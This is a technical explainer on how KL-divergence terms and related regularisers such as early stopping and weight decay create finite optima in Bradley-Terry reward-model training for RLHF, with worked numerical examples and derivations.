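# How KL-divergence regularisation changes the optimum in preference-based reward modelling

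## How does a reward model learn from preferences, and where can a KL term enter?

A reward model is a neural network that gives a piece of text a numerical score. Developers of language models train one because nobody can write down a formula for a helpful answer, but most people can pick the better of two answers. The network learns from many such choices. Developers then train the language model further to produce text that scores highly. This whole procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

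Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far one probability distribution is from another. A KL term regularises a training objective by penalising movement away from a fixed distribution, and so changes which solution is best. The change is unusually stark in reward modelling, because the standard objective often has no best solution at any finite score, and a KL term can supply one. RLHF has two training stages after the language model's initial training. Practitioners can add a KL term to either stage, but its effect depends on which one they choose.

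### From one comparison to a score

An annotator might see the prompt "Why is the sky blue?" and two responses. Response A explains that air scatters blue light more strongly than red. Response B claims that the sky reflects the sea. The annotator picks A. The prompt, the preferred response and the rejected response make one row of training data. Real datasets have many thousands of rows. *On the Robustness of Reward Models for Language Model Alignment* (Hong, Lee and colleagues, 2025) used a training set of 51,200.

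*Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* (Calandriello, Guo and colleagues, 2024) describes the traditional method in two steps. Developers first fit a reward model to the comparisons, then train the language model to produce responses with a high average score from the reward model, while keeping the language model near its starting point. The language model being trained is called the policy and is written $\pi(y \mid x)$, the probability of response $y$ given prompt $x$.

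The reward model is usually built from a language model too. Developers add a small linear layer that turns the network's final hidden state (its internal summary of the text) into a single number $r(x, y)$, as Lambert explains in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*.

Annotators supply choices and the network outputs scores, so training needs a rule that connects them. The standard rule is the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. It assumes that each item has a positive strength and that A beats B with probability equal to A's strength divided by the sum of both strengths. If the strength of a response is $e^{r}$, dividing top and bottom by $e^{r_A}$ gives

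$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{e^{r_A}}{e^{r_A}+e^{r_B}} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_A-r_B)}} = \sigma(r_A - r_B),$$

where $\sigma$ is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that turns any real number into a probability. The quantity inside it is the margin $m$, the score of the preferred response minus the score of the rejected one. The probability $\mu = \sigma(m)$ that the model assigns to the annotator's actual choice is the preference probability. If A scores 1.5 and B scores 0.3, the margin is 1.2 and $\mu$ is about 0.77.

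Training makes the observed choices as probable as possible, which amounts to minimising the average over all rows of

$$\mathcal{L}(m) = -\log \sigma(m) = \log(1 + e^{-m}).$$

The loss in the example is 0.263, using natural logarithms as in all the calculations here. If the two scores were swapped, the margin would be −1.2 and the loss would be 1.463. The slope of the loss with respect to the margin is $\sigma(m) - 1$, or −0.23 at a margin of 1.2. This slope is negative at every finite margin, so a gradient step on this comparison always increases the margin between A and B.

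Adding 10 to both scores gives A 11.5 and B 10.3, but the margin is still 1.2, so the preference probability and the loss stay the same. The constant could even differ between prompts, because each comparison pairs two responses to the same prompt. A score of 1.5 therefore means nothing by itself. For this reason, when Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) compared reward models of different sizes in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, they shifted each model's scores so that the starting policy averaged zero. Because the loss depends only on margins, the optimum of reward-model training specifies margins rather than individual scores.

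### KL divergence and its direction

For two distributions $q$ and $p$ over the same outcomes,

$$\mathrm{KL}(q \,\|\, p) = \sum_i q_i \log \frac{q_i}{p_i}.$$

The KL divergence $\mathrm{KL}(q \,\|\, p)$ is the average of $\log(q/p)$ over outcomes drawn from $q$. It is zero when the two distributions agree and positive otherwise. Swapping $q$ and $p$ generally changes the value, so it is not a true distance, though people in the field often call it "KL distance".

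Two outcomes are enough to see this. Let $q$ put 0.9 on A and 0.1 on B, and let $p$ put 0.5 on each. Then

$$\mathrm{KL}(q \,\|\, p) = 0.9 \log 1.8 + 0.1 \log 0.2 \approx 0.368,$$
$$\mathrm{KL}(p \,\|\, q) = 0.5 \log \tfrac{0.5}{0.9} + 0.5 \log \tfrac{0.5}{0.1} \approx 0.511.$$

The gap widens as $q$ approaches certainty. When $q$ assigns 0.99 to A, $\mathrm{KL}(q\|p)$ is 0.637 and $\mathrm{KL}(p\|q)$ is 1.614. As that probability approaches 1, $\mathrm{KL}(q\|p)$ approaches $\log 2$, about 0.693, while $\mathrm{KL}(p\|q)$ grows without limit, because $p$ still assigns probability one half to an outcome that has almost no probability under $q$.

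For a policy, the usual choice is $\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})$, where $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is a fixed reference policy, most often the model from the previous training stage. The average is taken over text that the trained policy produces. Lambert notes that the penalty is large when the new model puts substantial probability on text to which the reference model gives very little. With the same numbers as before, the penalty is larger for taking up a rare response than for abandoning a common one. The KL is 1.614 when the policy splits evenly between A and B but the reference gives B only 1%, and 0.637 when the reference splits evenly but the policy gives B only 1%.

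### The ordinary loss is already a KL divergence

The phrase "adding a KL term to the reward-model loss" invites a misunderstanding, because the loss without any addition is a KL divergence. Lai, Song and colleagues (2025), in *The Principles of Diffusion Models*, write out the identity. Let $y$ be the label, 1 if the annotator chose A and 0 if B, and let $\mathrm{Bern}(y)$ be the two-outcome distribution that gives A probability $y$. Let $\mu$ here be the model's probability for A. Then

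$$-\big[y \log \mu + (1-y)\log(1-\mu)\big] = \mathrm{KL}\big(\mathrm{Bern}(y) \,\|\, \mathrm{Bern}(\mu)\big) + H(y),$$

where $H(y)$ is the entropy of the label, a measure of how divided the annotators are. The model cannot change $H(y)$, so minimising the loss is the same thing as minimising the KL from labels to predictions. When $y = 1$ the entropy is zero and the KL is $1 \cdot \log(1/\mu) = -\log \mu$, which is exactly the Bradley-Terry loss. The 0.263 computed above is a KL divergence, and it measures how far a prediction of 0.77 falls short of a label of 1.

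The reward model's loss already contains a KL term, which pulls the prediction towards the annotators' labels. If the annotators were unanimous, this term pulls the prediction towards certainty. Regularising the reward model with KL therefore means adding a second KL term that pulls the prediction towards something other than the labels.

Whether the loss has a minimum at a finite margin depends on the labels. Suppose ten people judge the pair and seven choose A, so that $y = 0.7$. The entropy contributes a constant 0.611, and the KL part falls to zero when the predicted probability $\mu$ is 0.7, at a margin of $\log(0.7/0.3) \approx 0.85$. This is an interior optimum, because the margin is finite and $\mu$ is strictly between 0 and 1. If all ten choose A, only $\mu = 1$ would match the labels, and no finite margin produces it. The loss approaches zero as the margin grows but never reaches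 it, which makes this a boundary optimum. Preference datasets commonly store each pair once, as a winner and a loser, so $y = 1$ in those rows.

### Two places for a KL term

One place for the extra term is the reward-model loss. The fixed distribution is then a prior over preferences, a statement of what to believe about a pair before anyone has judged it. In the simplest version the prior is an even split and the loss becomes

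$$-\log \mu + \lambda\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\mathrm{Bern}(\mu) \,\|\, \mathrm{Bern}(\tfrac12)\big),$$

with $\lambda$ setting the weight of the prior. Raising the margin in the sky example from 1.2 to 3 lowers the first part from 0.263 to 0.049, but raises the KL to the even split from 0.152 to 0.502. The two parts now pull in opposite directions, which they never do in the ordinary loss.

Hong, Tang and Wang (2026), in *Bayesian Preference Learning for Test-Time Steerable Reward Models*, use a richer version. Their network outputs a whole distribution over the preference probability instead of a single value. The distribution is a Beta distribution, $\mathrm{Beta}(a, b)$, which has mean $a/(a+b)$ and a concentration $\tau = a + b$ that says how sharply it peaks. The mean is $\mu = \sigma(m)$, as in Bradley-Terry, and $\tau$ comes from a separate confidence output. The added term is

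$$\lambda\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\mathrm{Beta}(\mu\tau, (1-\mu)\tau) \,\|\, \mathrm{Beta}(a_0, b_0)\big),$$

and they set the prior to $\mathrm{Beta}(1,1)$, which treats every preference probability as equally likely. The prediction stands first and the prior second. In the KL hidden inside the ordinary loss the prediction stands second, after the labels.

The other place is the policy's objective. Here the reward model is finished and its scores no longer change. Training looks for the policy that maximises

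$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\big),$$

an arrangement known as KL control. Suppose the reference policy answers the sky question with A or B equally often. Its average score is 0.90. A policy that gives A nine times in ten averages 1.38, at a KL of 0.368 from the reference. If $\beta = 0.1$ the penalty is 0.037, and the move pays for itself easily.

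We use separate letters for the two weights because notation varies between papers. Calandriello and colleagues call the policy weight $\tau$, and Lambert calls it $\lambda$. Below, $\lambda$ is the weight in the reward-model loss and $\beta$ is the policy weight.

The reward-model KL term compares probabilities for which of two given responses wins, while the policy KL term compares distributions over every text the language model could produce. A KL of 0.5 in one therefore can't be compared with a KL of 0.5 in the other. Because the policy term acts only after the scores are fixed, changing $\beta$ can't shrink a margin that reward-model training has already inflated. It can only limit how far the policy moves in response.

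Lambert describes the penalty for diverging from a reference policy as the most popular form of regularisation in RLHF as of 2026, but reports that most reward models have no regularisation beyond the standard loss.

### Two problems under one name

The literature credits KL terms with preventing "over-optimisation", and authors use that word for two different failures.

In this report, *reward over-optimisation* means the policy failure that Gao and colleagues studied. They used a large "gold" reward model in place of human judgement and trained smaller reward models on its labels. When they optimised policies against the smaller models, the gold score rose at first and later fell, even as the smaller models' scores kept rising. This is an example of Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

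In their 2025 robustness paper, Hong and colleagues define "RM over-optimization" differently, as when a reward model's accuracy rises on the training comparisons and on new ones of the same kind, but stalls or drops on unseen prompts or on responses from unfamiliar language models. This definition doesn't involve a policy, and a plainer name for the problem is *reward-model overfitting*. According to Lambert, practitioners most commonly train a reward model for a single pass through the data to avoid it.

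The 2026 paper on Beta priors is closer to this second usage. Hong and colleagues describe over-optimisation as preference probabilities converging to 1, and they state that their theorem guarantees its prevention. The theorem shows that the loss for one comparison has its minimum at a finite concentration and a preference probability below 1. This result concerns the reward model's confidence and does not involve a policy, so readers who use Gao's definition of over-optimisation will mistake it for a guarantee about policies trained against the model.

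*Iterative Data Smoothing* (Zhu, Jordan and Jiao, 2024) distinguishes "reward overfitting" from "reward overoptimization". The over-optimisation chapter of *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* makes a similar distinction, attributing overfitting to data too narrow for the eventual test and over-optimisation to relying too heavily on an external signal.

Overfitting a reward model and over-optimising a policy against it are separate problems, but the first can lead to the second, as a small example from Zhu and colleagues shows. Three options have true rewards 1, 0 and 0. The dataset compares options 1 and 2 a thousand times, but options 1 and 3 only once. Under the Bradley-Terry model, option 3 wins that single comparison with probability $1 - \sigma(1)$, about 0.27. If it does, the reward model overfits by treating one unlucky label as certain, and the fitted score of option 3 exceeds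 that of option 1 by an infinite amount. A policy trained to maximise the fitted score then chooses option 3 and earns a true reward of zero.

Over-optimisation can begin without overfitting. A reward model may predict held-out comparisons well but have learned only from responses like those in its dataset, while policy training may move towards different kinds of responses. Lai and colleagues therefore recommend collecting comparisons from models close to the intended policy, so that the learned reward is more reliable for the kinds of responses the policy will produce.

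## Why does the ordinary preference loss push margins without bound?

When an annotator prefers response A to response B, the slope of the ordinary loss with respect to the margin $m$ is $-(1-\sigma(m))$. This is negative at every finite margin, so the loss keeps falling as the margin grows and has no minimum.

| Margin $m$ | Preference probability $\sigma(m)$ | Loss | Slope |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.731 | 0.313 | −0.269 |
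| 3 | 0.953 | 0.0486 | −0.0474 |
| 5 | 0.993 | 0.00672 | −0.00669 |
| 10 | 0.99995 | 0.0000454 | −0.0000454 |

At large margins the loss and the size of its slope are both close to $e^{-m}$, so each extra unit of margin divides them by about 2.7. The push towards a larger margin becomes very weak but never changes direction. A margin of 10 implies that about one annotator in 22,000 would choose B. One person's choice is not enough evidence for that, yet raising the margin to 11 would still reduce the loss slightly.

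### Several judgements of the same pair

Now suppose $n$ people judge the pair and $k$ of them choose A. The total loss is

$$-k\log\sigma(m) - (n-k)\log(1-\sigma(m)),$$

and its slope is $n\sigma(m) - k$. The slope is zero when $\sigma(m) = k/n$, which gives

$$m^* = \log\frac{k}{n-k}.$$

This formula gives the 0.85 already found for seven votes out of ten, 2.20 for nine out of ten and 4.60 for 99 out of 100. When the vote is unanimous, the denominator is zero and the formula gives no finite margin. A single dissenting vote keeps the margin finite, because the loss on that vote grows almost in proportion to the margin while the gains on the other votes shrink exponentially.

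The same formula holds for a population of annotators. *Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization* (Wills, Li and colleagues, 2026) studies a method that trains a policy directly on comparisons with the same logistic loss, where margins can diverge in the same way. If a share $\eta$ of annotators prefers the first response, the best margin is $\log(\eta/(1-\eta))$, which is infinite only when $\eta$ is 0 or 1. A 70–30 split again gives a margin of 0.85.

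Training on one label per pair can't find the ideal margin. The label favours A with probability 0.7 and B with probability 0.3, but the observed frequency from a single label is either 1 or 0, so the best fit is a margin of plus or minus infinity. Even when the label favours the more popular response, a large margin predicts other annotators' choices poorly. The average loss on their labels is $\log(1+e^{-m}) + 0.3m$, which is 0.611 at the ideal margin, 1.51 at a margin of 5 and 3.00 at a margin of 10. Always predicting an even split gives a loss of 0.693, so any margin above about 1.8 does worse than that, even though it ranks the two responses correctly.

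Collecting more labels for the same pair would help quickly. With a 70–30 split, two annotators agree 58% of the time, five are unanimous 17% of the time, and ten less than 3% of the time. But developers usually spend their annotation budget on new pairs. Sun, Shen and Ton (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, contrast this practice with Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard that ranks language models by people's votes between their answers. The Arena data they describe had 130 models and more than 1.7 million comparisons, so each model took part in over 26,000 on average. In reward modelling, each response typically appears in only one comparison, which gives $N/2$ comparisons for $N$ responses, whereas estimating $N$ separate scores from random comparisons takes at least on the order of $N\log N$ comparisons.

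### Comparisons among many responses

When responses appear in more than one comparison, the pattern of wins determines whether the best scores are finite. These scores are called the maximum-likelihood estimate because they make the observed choices as probable as possible. Bong and Rinaldo (2021), in *Generalized Results for the Existence and Consistency of the MLE*, give the classical condition for a unique finite estimate, which they credit to Zermelo (1929) and Ford (1957). For every way of splitting the responses into two non-empty groups, each group must have at least one win over the other. The estimate is then unique once the arbitrary constant in the scores is fixed, for instance by making them sum to zero.

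A one-sided split, where one group of responses wins every comparison with the other, rules out a finite optimum. Training can add the same amount to all of the winning group's scores, which widens every margin between the groups and leaves the margins within each group unchanged. This lowers the loss however far apart the groups already are.

Suppose A beats B and B beats C. A never loses, so the split between A and the other two is one-sided. If A, B and C have scores of $2t$, $t$ and 0, the total loss is $2\log(1+e^{-t})$, which approaches zero as $t$ grows. The loss still approaches zero if A also beats C, since all three comparisons agree with the order A, B, C.

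If C beats A instead, the three wins form a cycle and every split has wins in both directions. The margins $r_A - r_B$, $r_B - r_C$ and $r_C - r_A$ always sum to zero, so their average is zero. Because the loss curve is convex, the average loss is at least the loss at a margin of zero, which is $\log 2$. Equal scores achieve this minimum, so the best margins are all zero. The optimum is finite, but the model has learned only to give each item in a pair a 50% chance of winning. A larger network wouldn't help because, as Wills and colleagues point out, score differences sum to zero around any triangle whatever the network's capacity.

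A small amount of disagreement can fix the scale of the scores without erasing the order. Suppose A beats B three times, B beats C three times, and C beats A once. By symmetry the margin between A and B equals the margin between B and C, and the total loss is

$$6\log(1+e^{-m}) + \log(1+e^{2m}).$$

Setting the slope to zero gives $m \approx 0.91$. The single upset makes all the margins finite, including those for pairs without an upset.

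Collecting more comparisons of the same kind therefore need not help. Lambert describes how annotators for InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model trained with RLHF, ranked between four and nine responses to each prompt. A ranking of nine responses yields 36 pairwise comparisons, but they all follow the same order, so the top response never loses and the best scores are still infinite. The optimum here can be finite only if some judgements conflict.

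The condition can also fail because no item in one group is compared with any item in another. *Ranking in the generalized Bradley-Terry models when the strong connection condition fails* (2014) notes that doubling the strength of every item in one group then leaves the likelihood unchanged. On the score scale, this adds $\log 2$ to the whole group. This is harmless between prompts, where nobody needs to compare the scores, but it means that only an isolated pair's own label determines its margin. If every response appears in exactly one comparison, each pair has one response with no losses and one with no wins.

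Repeated judgements make a finite estimate likely. According to *Convergence analysis of a family of Zermelo-type iterations for the Bradley–Terry model* (2026), it is enough that the comparisons connect all the items and every compared pair has at least one win each way. Suppose there are four responses and the strongest beats the weakest 70% of the time. If each compared pair is judged at least $L$ times, the paper's bound implies that this condition holds with probability at least $1 - 12 \times 0.7^L$, which is 0.66 for ten judgements and 0.99 for twenty. A pair judged only once cannot have a win each way.

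Pairs with very different scores need more judgements than close ones. Bong and Rinaldo weight each comparison by $\sigma(g)(1-\sigma(g))$, where $g$ is the true difference in scores. The weight is 0.25 for evenly matched items but 0.0066 for a difference of 5, so about 38 comparisons at that difference supply as much information as one between evenly matched items. Wins by the lower-scoring item keep the estimate finite, but they are rare in such pairs.

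A large dataset doesn't remove the problem if some pairs remain rare. Zhu and colleagues prove that the estimate converges to the true rewards as the number of comparisons grows, provided that each pair's frequency stays fixed. They also prove that for any dataset size $n > 500$ there is a three-option problem in which, with probability at least 0.09, the loss on new comparisons exceeds the best possible loss by an arbitrarily large amount. Their construction gives one pair a frequency of $1/n$, so the expected number of judgements of that pair stays at one as the dataset grows. The pair appears exactly once with probability of about 0.37, and the weaker option then wins with probability 0.27, so the probability of both is about 0.099. Preference datasets for language models grow in much the same way, since new comparisons mostly involve new responses.

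### Networks that can fit every label

So far each response has had its own adjustable score. A reward model computes its scores from shared weights instead, which is why it can score responses that nobody has compared. Sun and colleagues trace this approach to Springall, who in 1973 expressed the score of an item as a weighted sum of its features. The last layer of a reward model has this form. If $h$ is the network's final hidden state and $w$ the weights of the last layer, the margin for comparison $i$ is

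$$m_i = w^\top d_i, \qquad d_i = h(x_i, y_i^{\text{preferred}}) - h(x_i, y_i^{\text{rejected}}).$$

With the features fixed, fitting the weights is logistic regression on differences between features.

Shared weights can restore a finite optimum even when each pair has only one label, depending on how much the network pools evidence across pairs. For example, suppose a network is trained on ten pairs, each with a longer and a shorter answer, and can detect only the difference in length, which is the same in all ten. If annotators prefer the longer answer in seven pairs, the model must give all ten the same margin in favour of length. The formula for repeated judgements then applies, and the best margin is 0.85. A more capable network could tell the ten pairs apart and fit each label separately, and the margins would again have no finite optimum.

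*The existence of maximum likelihood estimates in the Bradley-Terry model* connects the condition on wins to the conditions Albert and Anderson published in 1984 for logistic regression. In logistic regression, the clearest case without a finite optimum is linearly separable data, where some $w$ gives every comparison a positive margin. Multiplying that $w$ by a constant above one enlarges every margin and lowers every loss. For three comparisons with margins of 0.5, 1 and 2, the average loss is 0.305. Making the weights ten times as large reduces it to 0.0023 without changing which response the model prefers in any pair.

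Data are easy to separate with enough features. Wu, Bartlett and colleagues (2025), in *Benefits of Early Stopping in Gradient Descent for Overparameterized Logistic Regression*, note that data are always separable when their feature vectors are linearly independent, whatever the labels are. A last layer with a few thousand weights may not separate tens of thousands of comparisons, but developers commonly train the rest of the network too. Hong and colleagues' (2026) reward models started from language models with three and four billion parameters. A parameter count doesn't prove that training will fit every label, but at this scale there is little reason to expect limited capacity to prevent it.

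Sun and colleagues prove a more favourable result for suitably constrained networks. A neural reward model's predicted probabilities approach the true ones as comparisons accumulate, even with one comparison per pair. They assume that the true reward is a smooth function of the features, that the network belongs to a restricted class, and that training comes close enough to the best fit within that class. They measure error by a truncated KL divergence, which caps the log ratio between true and predicted probabilities. Without the cap, a single near-certain prediction in the wrong direction could make the error arbitrarily large. The theorem gives good reason to expect pooling to work with enough data, but because of the cap it does not rule out extreme margins on a few pairs.

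### How quickly margins grow

An optimum at infinity doesn't imply that training gets anywhere near it. Consider one comparison whose margin starts at zero and follows the slope of the loss in very small steps. Let $t$ be the number of steps multiplied by the step size. Then

$$\frac{dm}{dt} = \frac{1}{1+e^m}, \qquad\text{so}\qquad m + e^m = t + 1.$$

For large $t$ the margin is close to $\log t$, so each tenfold increase in training time adds about 2.3 to it. Reaching a margin of 20 would require a training time of about 485 million.

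Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017), in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, prove that many comparisons together behave similarly. They consider a linear model, separable data and plain gradient descent with a small enough fixed step. The weights then follow

$$w(t) = \hat{w}\log t + \rho(t),$$

where $\hat{w}$ is a fixed vector and the remainder $\rho(t)$ grows far more slowly than $\log t$ if it grows at all. The length of the weight vector goes to infinity, but its direction settles on that of $\hat w$. Among all weight vectors of a given length, this direction makes the smallest margin in the data as large as possible. It emerges because comparisons with large margins contribute exponentially little to the gradient, so late in training almost all of the gradient comes from the pairs with the smallest margins.

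The training loss falls roughly as $1/t$, while the error in the direction of the weights shrinks only as $1/\log t$ for almost all datasets. Training can therefore keep changing the model's decisions after the loss is tiny. Soudry and colleagues illustrate this with an image classifier trained on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs. Between epochs 50 and 4,000 (an epoch is one pass through the data), its error on validation images fell from 12.4% to 8.9%, but its validation loss rose from 0.52 to 1.18. The loss rose because the growing weights made the classifier more confident in its remaining mistakes.

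They conclude that a rising validation loss is not a good reason to stop training, and that developers should watch the error rate instead. This is sensible for a classifier that only has to choose a label, but less reassuring for a reward model, because policy training uses the sizes of the scores as well as their order. Doubling every score has the same effect on the best policy as halving $\beta$, the weight of the policy's KL penalty.

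Wu and colleagues are more pessimistic about training to convergence. They study linear logistic regression with more features than examples, where the labels are noisy but the training data are still separable. As gradient descent continues, the model's loss on new data goes to infinity and its predicted probabilities stay wrong by at least a constant amount. If training stops at a well-chosen time, both errors vanish as the dataset grows. They also identify problems where any model that fits every training label needs exponentially many examples to reach a low error rate, while early stopping needs only polynomially many. These results conflict only partly with those of Soudry and colleagues, since the error rate can fall in one experiment and still be high in other problems. The noisy setting seems more relevant to preference data, because annotators often disagree.

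Neither analysis describes reward-model training exactly. Soudry and colleagues extend their theorem to deep networks only in special cases, such as training a single layer after the network's activation pattern has stopped changing. In their experiments, the optimiser Adam, which adapts the step size for each weight, did not converge to the same direction as gradient descent. Developers often train reward models with a close variant of Adam, so the logarithmic rate and the limiting direction are rough guides at best. The lack of a finite minimum is a more robust result because it comes from the loss and the data, not the optimiser.

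### Early stopping and weight decay

The most common way to limit margin growth is to train for one epoch. *RLBFF* (2025), a paper on training reward models from yes-or-no judgements about particular qualities of a response, trains its Bradley-Terry models for only one epoch because they are "known to overfit beyond 1 epoch". It trains its generative reward models, which output their judgements as text, for three. Zhu and colleagues attribute the observation behind this practice to the InstructGPT developers, who found that loss on held-out comparisons could rise after the first epoch.

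The calculations above suggest why the first epoch differs from later ones. When the network first trains on a comparison, the margin it assigns reflects only what it has learned from other comparisons. Each step in the first epoch therefore follows, on average, the slope of the loss over the whole population of annotators and pairs. For any pair on which people disagree, a finite margin minimises this loss. From the second epoch on, the network has already trained on each label, and repeated steps move it towards the optimum for the training set, where margins may be infinite.

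This protection depends on each comparison being reasonably new. When a prompt has nine ranked responses, each response appears in eight comparisons. Shuffling these comparisons through the dataset lets the network train on the same response up to eight times in one epoch. Lambert reports that this shuffling made reward models overfit. The fix was to put all the comparisons for a prompt into one batch and average their losses, so that each prompt contributes a single update.

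Training for one epoch leaves margins finite but doesn't fix their values, which depend on the learning rate, the size of the dataset and how many similar comparisons it contains. The theory also doesn't determine exactly when to stop in practice, because the stopping time in Wu and colleagues' results depends on the true weights, which nobody knows. They present their result as a guarantee for an ideally tuned stopping time.

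Weight decay does create a finite optimum. In its simplest form it adds $\tfrac{c}{2}\|w\|^2$ to the loss, where $c$ sets its strength. Near infinity the penalty grows without limit while the preference loss has almost nothing left to gain, so the best weights are finite, and for a linear model they are unique. In the simplest case, with one comparison and one weight equal to the margin, the optimum satisfies

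$$\frac{1}{1+e^m} = c\,m.$$

Wu and colleagues show that early stopping and weight decay are close relatives. If $c$ is set to $1/t$, the two methods give weight vectors whose lengths differ by a factor between 0.585 and 3.415 and whose directions differ by at most 45 degrees. This holds for any smooth convex loss when training starts from zero with a small enough step. The one-comparison example stays well inside those limits:

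| Training time $t$ | Margin when training stops | Weight decay $c = 1/t$ | Best margin with weight decay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.18 | 0.1 | 1.63 |
| 100 | 4.57 | 0.01 | 3.36 |
| 1,000 | 6.90 | 0.001 | 5.25 |

Both methods restrain the margin indirectly, by limiting the weights. If the difference in the network's internal features were ten times as large in this example, a weight one tenth the size would produce the same margin with one hundredth of the penalty. With $c = 0.1$, the best margin would then rise from 1.63 to 5.25 and the predicted preference probability from 0.84 to 0.995, even though the annotator's choice is the same.

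## How does a KL term in the reward-model loss create a finite optimum?

Weight decay limits the margin only by limiting the network's weights, so the optimal margin depends on the scale of the network's features. A KL term can act directly on the prediction. The 2026 paper on Beta priors by Hong and colleagues adds such a term to the reward-model loss, which makes the optimal margin finite even when every annotator agrees on a pair. For such a pair, with the paper's choice of prior and a KL weight of $\lambda$, the optimal margin is $\log(1+1/\lambda)$, which is 0.69 for $\lambda = 1$ and 2.40 for $\lambda = 0.1$.

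### A distribution over the preference probability

Hong and colleagues treat the chance $z$ that an annotator will prefer A to B as unknown, and their network outputs a Beta distribution for it. Beta(8, 2), with concentration $\tau = 10$, and Beta(80, 20), with $\tau = 100$, both have a mean of 0.8, but 95% of the probability lies between 0.52 and 0.97 in the first and between about 0.72 and 0.87 in the second.

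The network computes two numbers for each response, a utility $u$ and a confidence score $s$. For a preferred response $w$ and a rejected response $l$,

$$\mu = \sigma(u_w - u_l), \qquad \tau = \mathrm{softplus}(s_w) + \mathrm{softplus}(s_l) + 1,$$

where $\mathrm{softplus}(x) = \log(1+e^x)$ turns any number into a positive one. The margin $m$ is the difference in utilities. Before the pair itself, the network also reads $N$ example comparisons that show whose standard it should apply, for instance a preference for refusing unsafe requests. In training $N$ was 1, 2, 4, 8 or 16.

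A Beta distribution is a natural choice here because it is a common prior for the probability of a yes-or-no outcome, as *Prior and Posterior Networks* (2021), a survey of related methods, describes. Older Bayesian versions of the Bradley-Terry model put a prior on the strength of every item. But Hong and colleagues point out that reward modelling usually compares two responses to a prompt, so each comparison has only one unknown probability.

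Their loss for one comparison is

$$\mathcal{L} = -\mathbb{E}_{z\sim q}[\log z] + \lambda(N)\,\mathrm{KL}\big(q \,\|\, \mathrm{Beta}(a_0,b_0)\big),$$

with $q = \mathrm{Beta}(\mu\tau,(1-\mu)\tau)$ and $\lambda(N) = \lambda/N$. More examples therefore mean a weaker KL term.

The first term, $\psi(\tau)-\psi(\mu\tau)$, is lower when the network gives the annotator's choice a higher probability. Here $\psi$ is the digamma function, the derivative of the logarithm of the gamma function. In the sky example, with a margin of 1.2, the term is 0.279 when the concentration $\tau$ is 10, and it approaches the ordinary loss of 0.263 as $\tau$ grows. The term falls whenever the margin or the concentration rises, so without the KL term, both would grow without limit.

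### Merging the two terms

Theorem 3.2 in the revised version of the paper proves that the loss has a finite optimum by rewriting the whole loss as a single KL divergence. Let $\nu = 1/\lambda(N) = N/\lambda$.

The density of the prior is proportional to $z^{a_0-1}(1-z)^{b_0-1}$, and dividing by the Beta function $B(a_0,b_0)$ makes it integrate to one. The KL term without its weight is therefore

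$$\mathbb{E}_q\big[\log q(z) - (a_0-1)\log z - (b_0-1)\log(1-z)\big] + \log B(a_0,b_0).$$

Now divide the loss by $\lambda(N)$. The first term of the loss becomes $-\nu\,\mathbb{E}_q[\log z]$, which has the same form as the $\log z$ term in the KL. Adding them gives

$$\frac{\mathcal{L}}{\lambda(N)} = \mathbb{E}_q\big[\log q(z) - (a_0+\nu-1)\log z - (b_0-1)\log(1-z)\big] + \log B(a_0,b_0).$$

The expression in brackets compares $q$ with another Beta density, one with $a_0+\nu$ in place of $a_0$. That density has its own normalising constant, so

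$$\mathcal{L} = \lambda(N)\,\mathrm{KL}\big(q \,\|\, \mathrm{Beta}(a_0+\nu,\,b_0)\big) + \lambda(N)\log\frac{B(a_0,b_0)}{B(a_0+\nu,b_0)}.$$

The network can't change the last term. The KL is zero only when $q$ equals its target, and the network can match the target because its output is also a Beta distribution. The optimum is therefore

$$\mu^* = \frac{a_0+\nu}{a_0+b_0+\nu}, \qquad \tau^* = a_0+b_0+\nu, \qquad m^* = \log\frac{a_0+\nu}{b_0}.$$

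All three are finite when $a_0$, $b_0$ and $\lambda(N)$ are positive. Hong and colleagues use the uniform prior, $a_0=b_0=1$, which gives a best margin of $\log(1+N/\lambda)$. The target concentration is then above 2, so the network's requirement that $\tau$ exceed 1 doesn't exclude it.

| $\lambda$ | Examples $N$ | $\lambda(N)$ | Best margin | Best $\mu$ | Best $\tau$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
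| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.69 | 0.667 | 3 |
| 0.1 | 1 | 0.1 | 2.40 | 0.917 | 12 |
| 0.1 | 4 | 0.025 | 3.71 | 0.976 | 42 |
| 0.1 | 16 | 0.00625 | 5.08 | 0.994 | 162 |

A direct calculation confirms the second row. If the network outputs $\mathrm{Beta}(a,1)$ and the prior is uniform, the loss simplifies to

$$\frac1a + \lambda(N)\Big(\log a + \frac1a - 1\Big).$$

With $\lambda(N)=0.1$, the regularised loss is 0.519 at $a=2$, 0.240 at $a=11$ and 0.372 at $a=100$. Going from $a=11$ to $a=100$ lowers the first term from 0.091 to 0.010, a drop of 0.081, but it raises the KL from 1.49 to 3.62, which adds 0.213 to the loss after multiplying by $\lambda(N)$.

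KL weights of 0.1, 0.01 and 0.001 give best margins of 2.40, 4.62 and 6.91, close to those that early stopping gave at training times of 10, 100 and 1,000. But the KL optimum doesn't change however long training continues, or when the network's features are made ten times as large.

The proof in the first version of the paper, from February 2026, establishes the theorem without finding the optimum. It relies on the loss going to infinity as $\mu$ approaches 0 or 1 and as $\tau$ approaches 0 or infinity, so the minimum must lie between these limits. In places the proof treats $\mu \to 1$ as symmetric to $\mu \to 0$, which is not quite right because the first term of the loss can go to infinity only when the model predicts against the annotator's choice. As $\mu$ approaches 1 at a fixed $\tau$, only the KL term goes to infinity, but that is enough for the theorem to hold.

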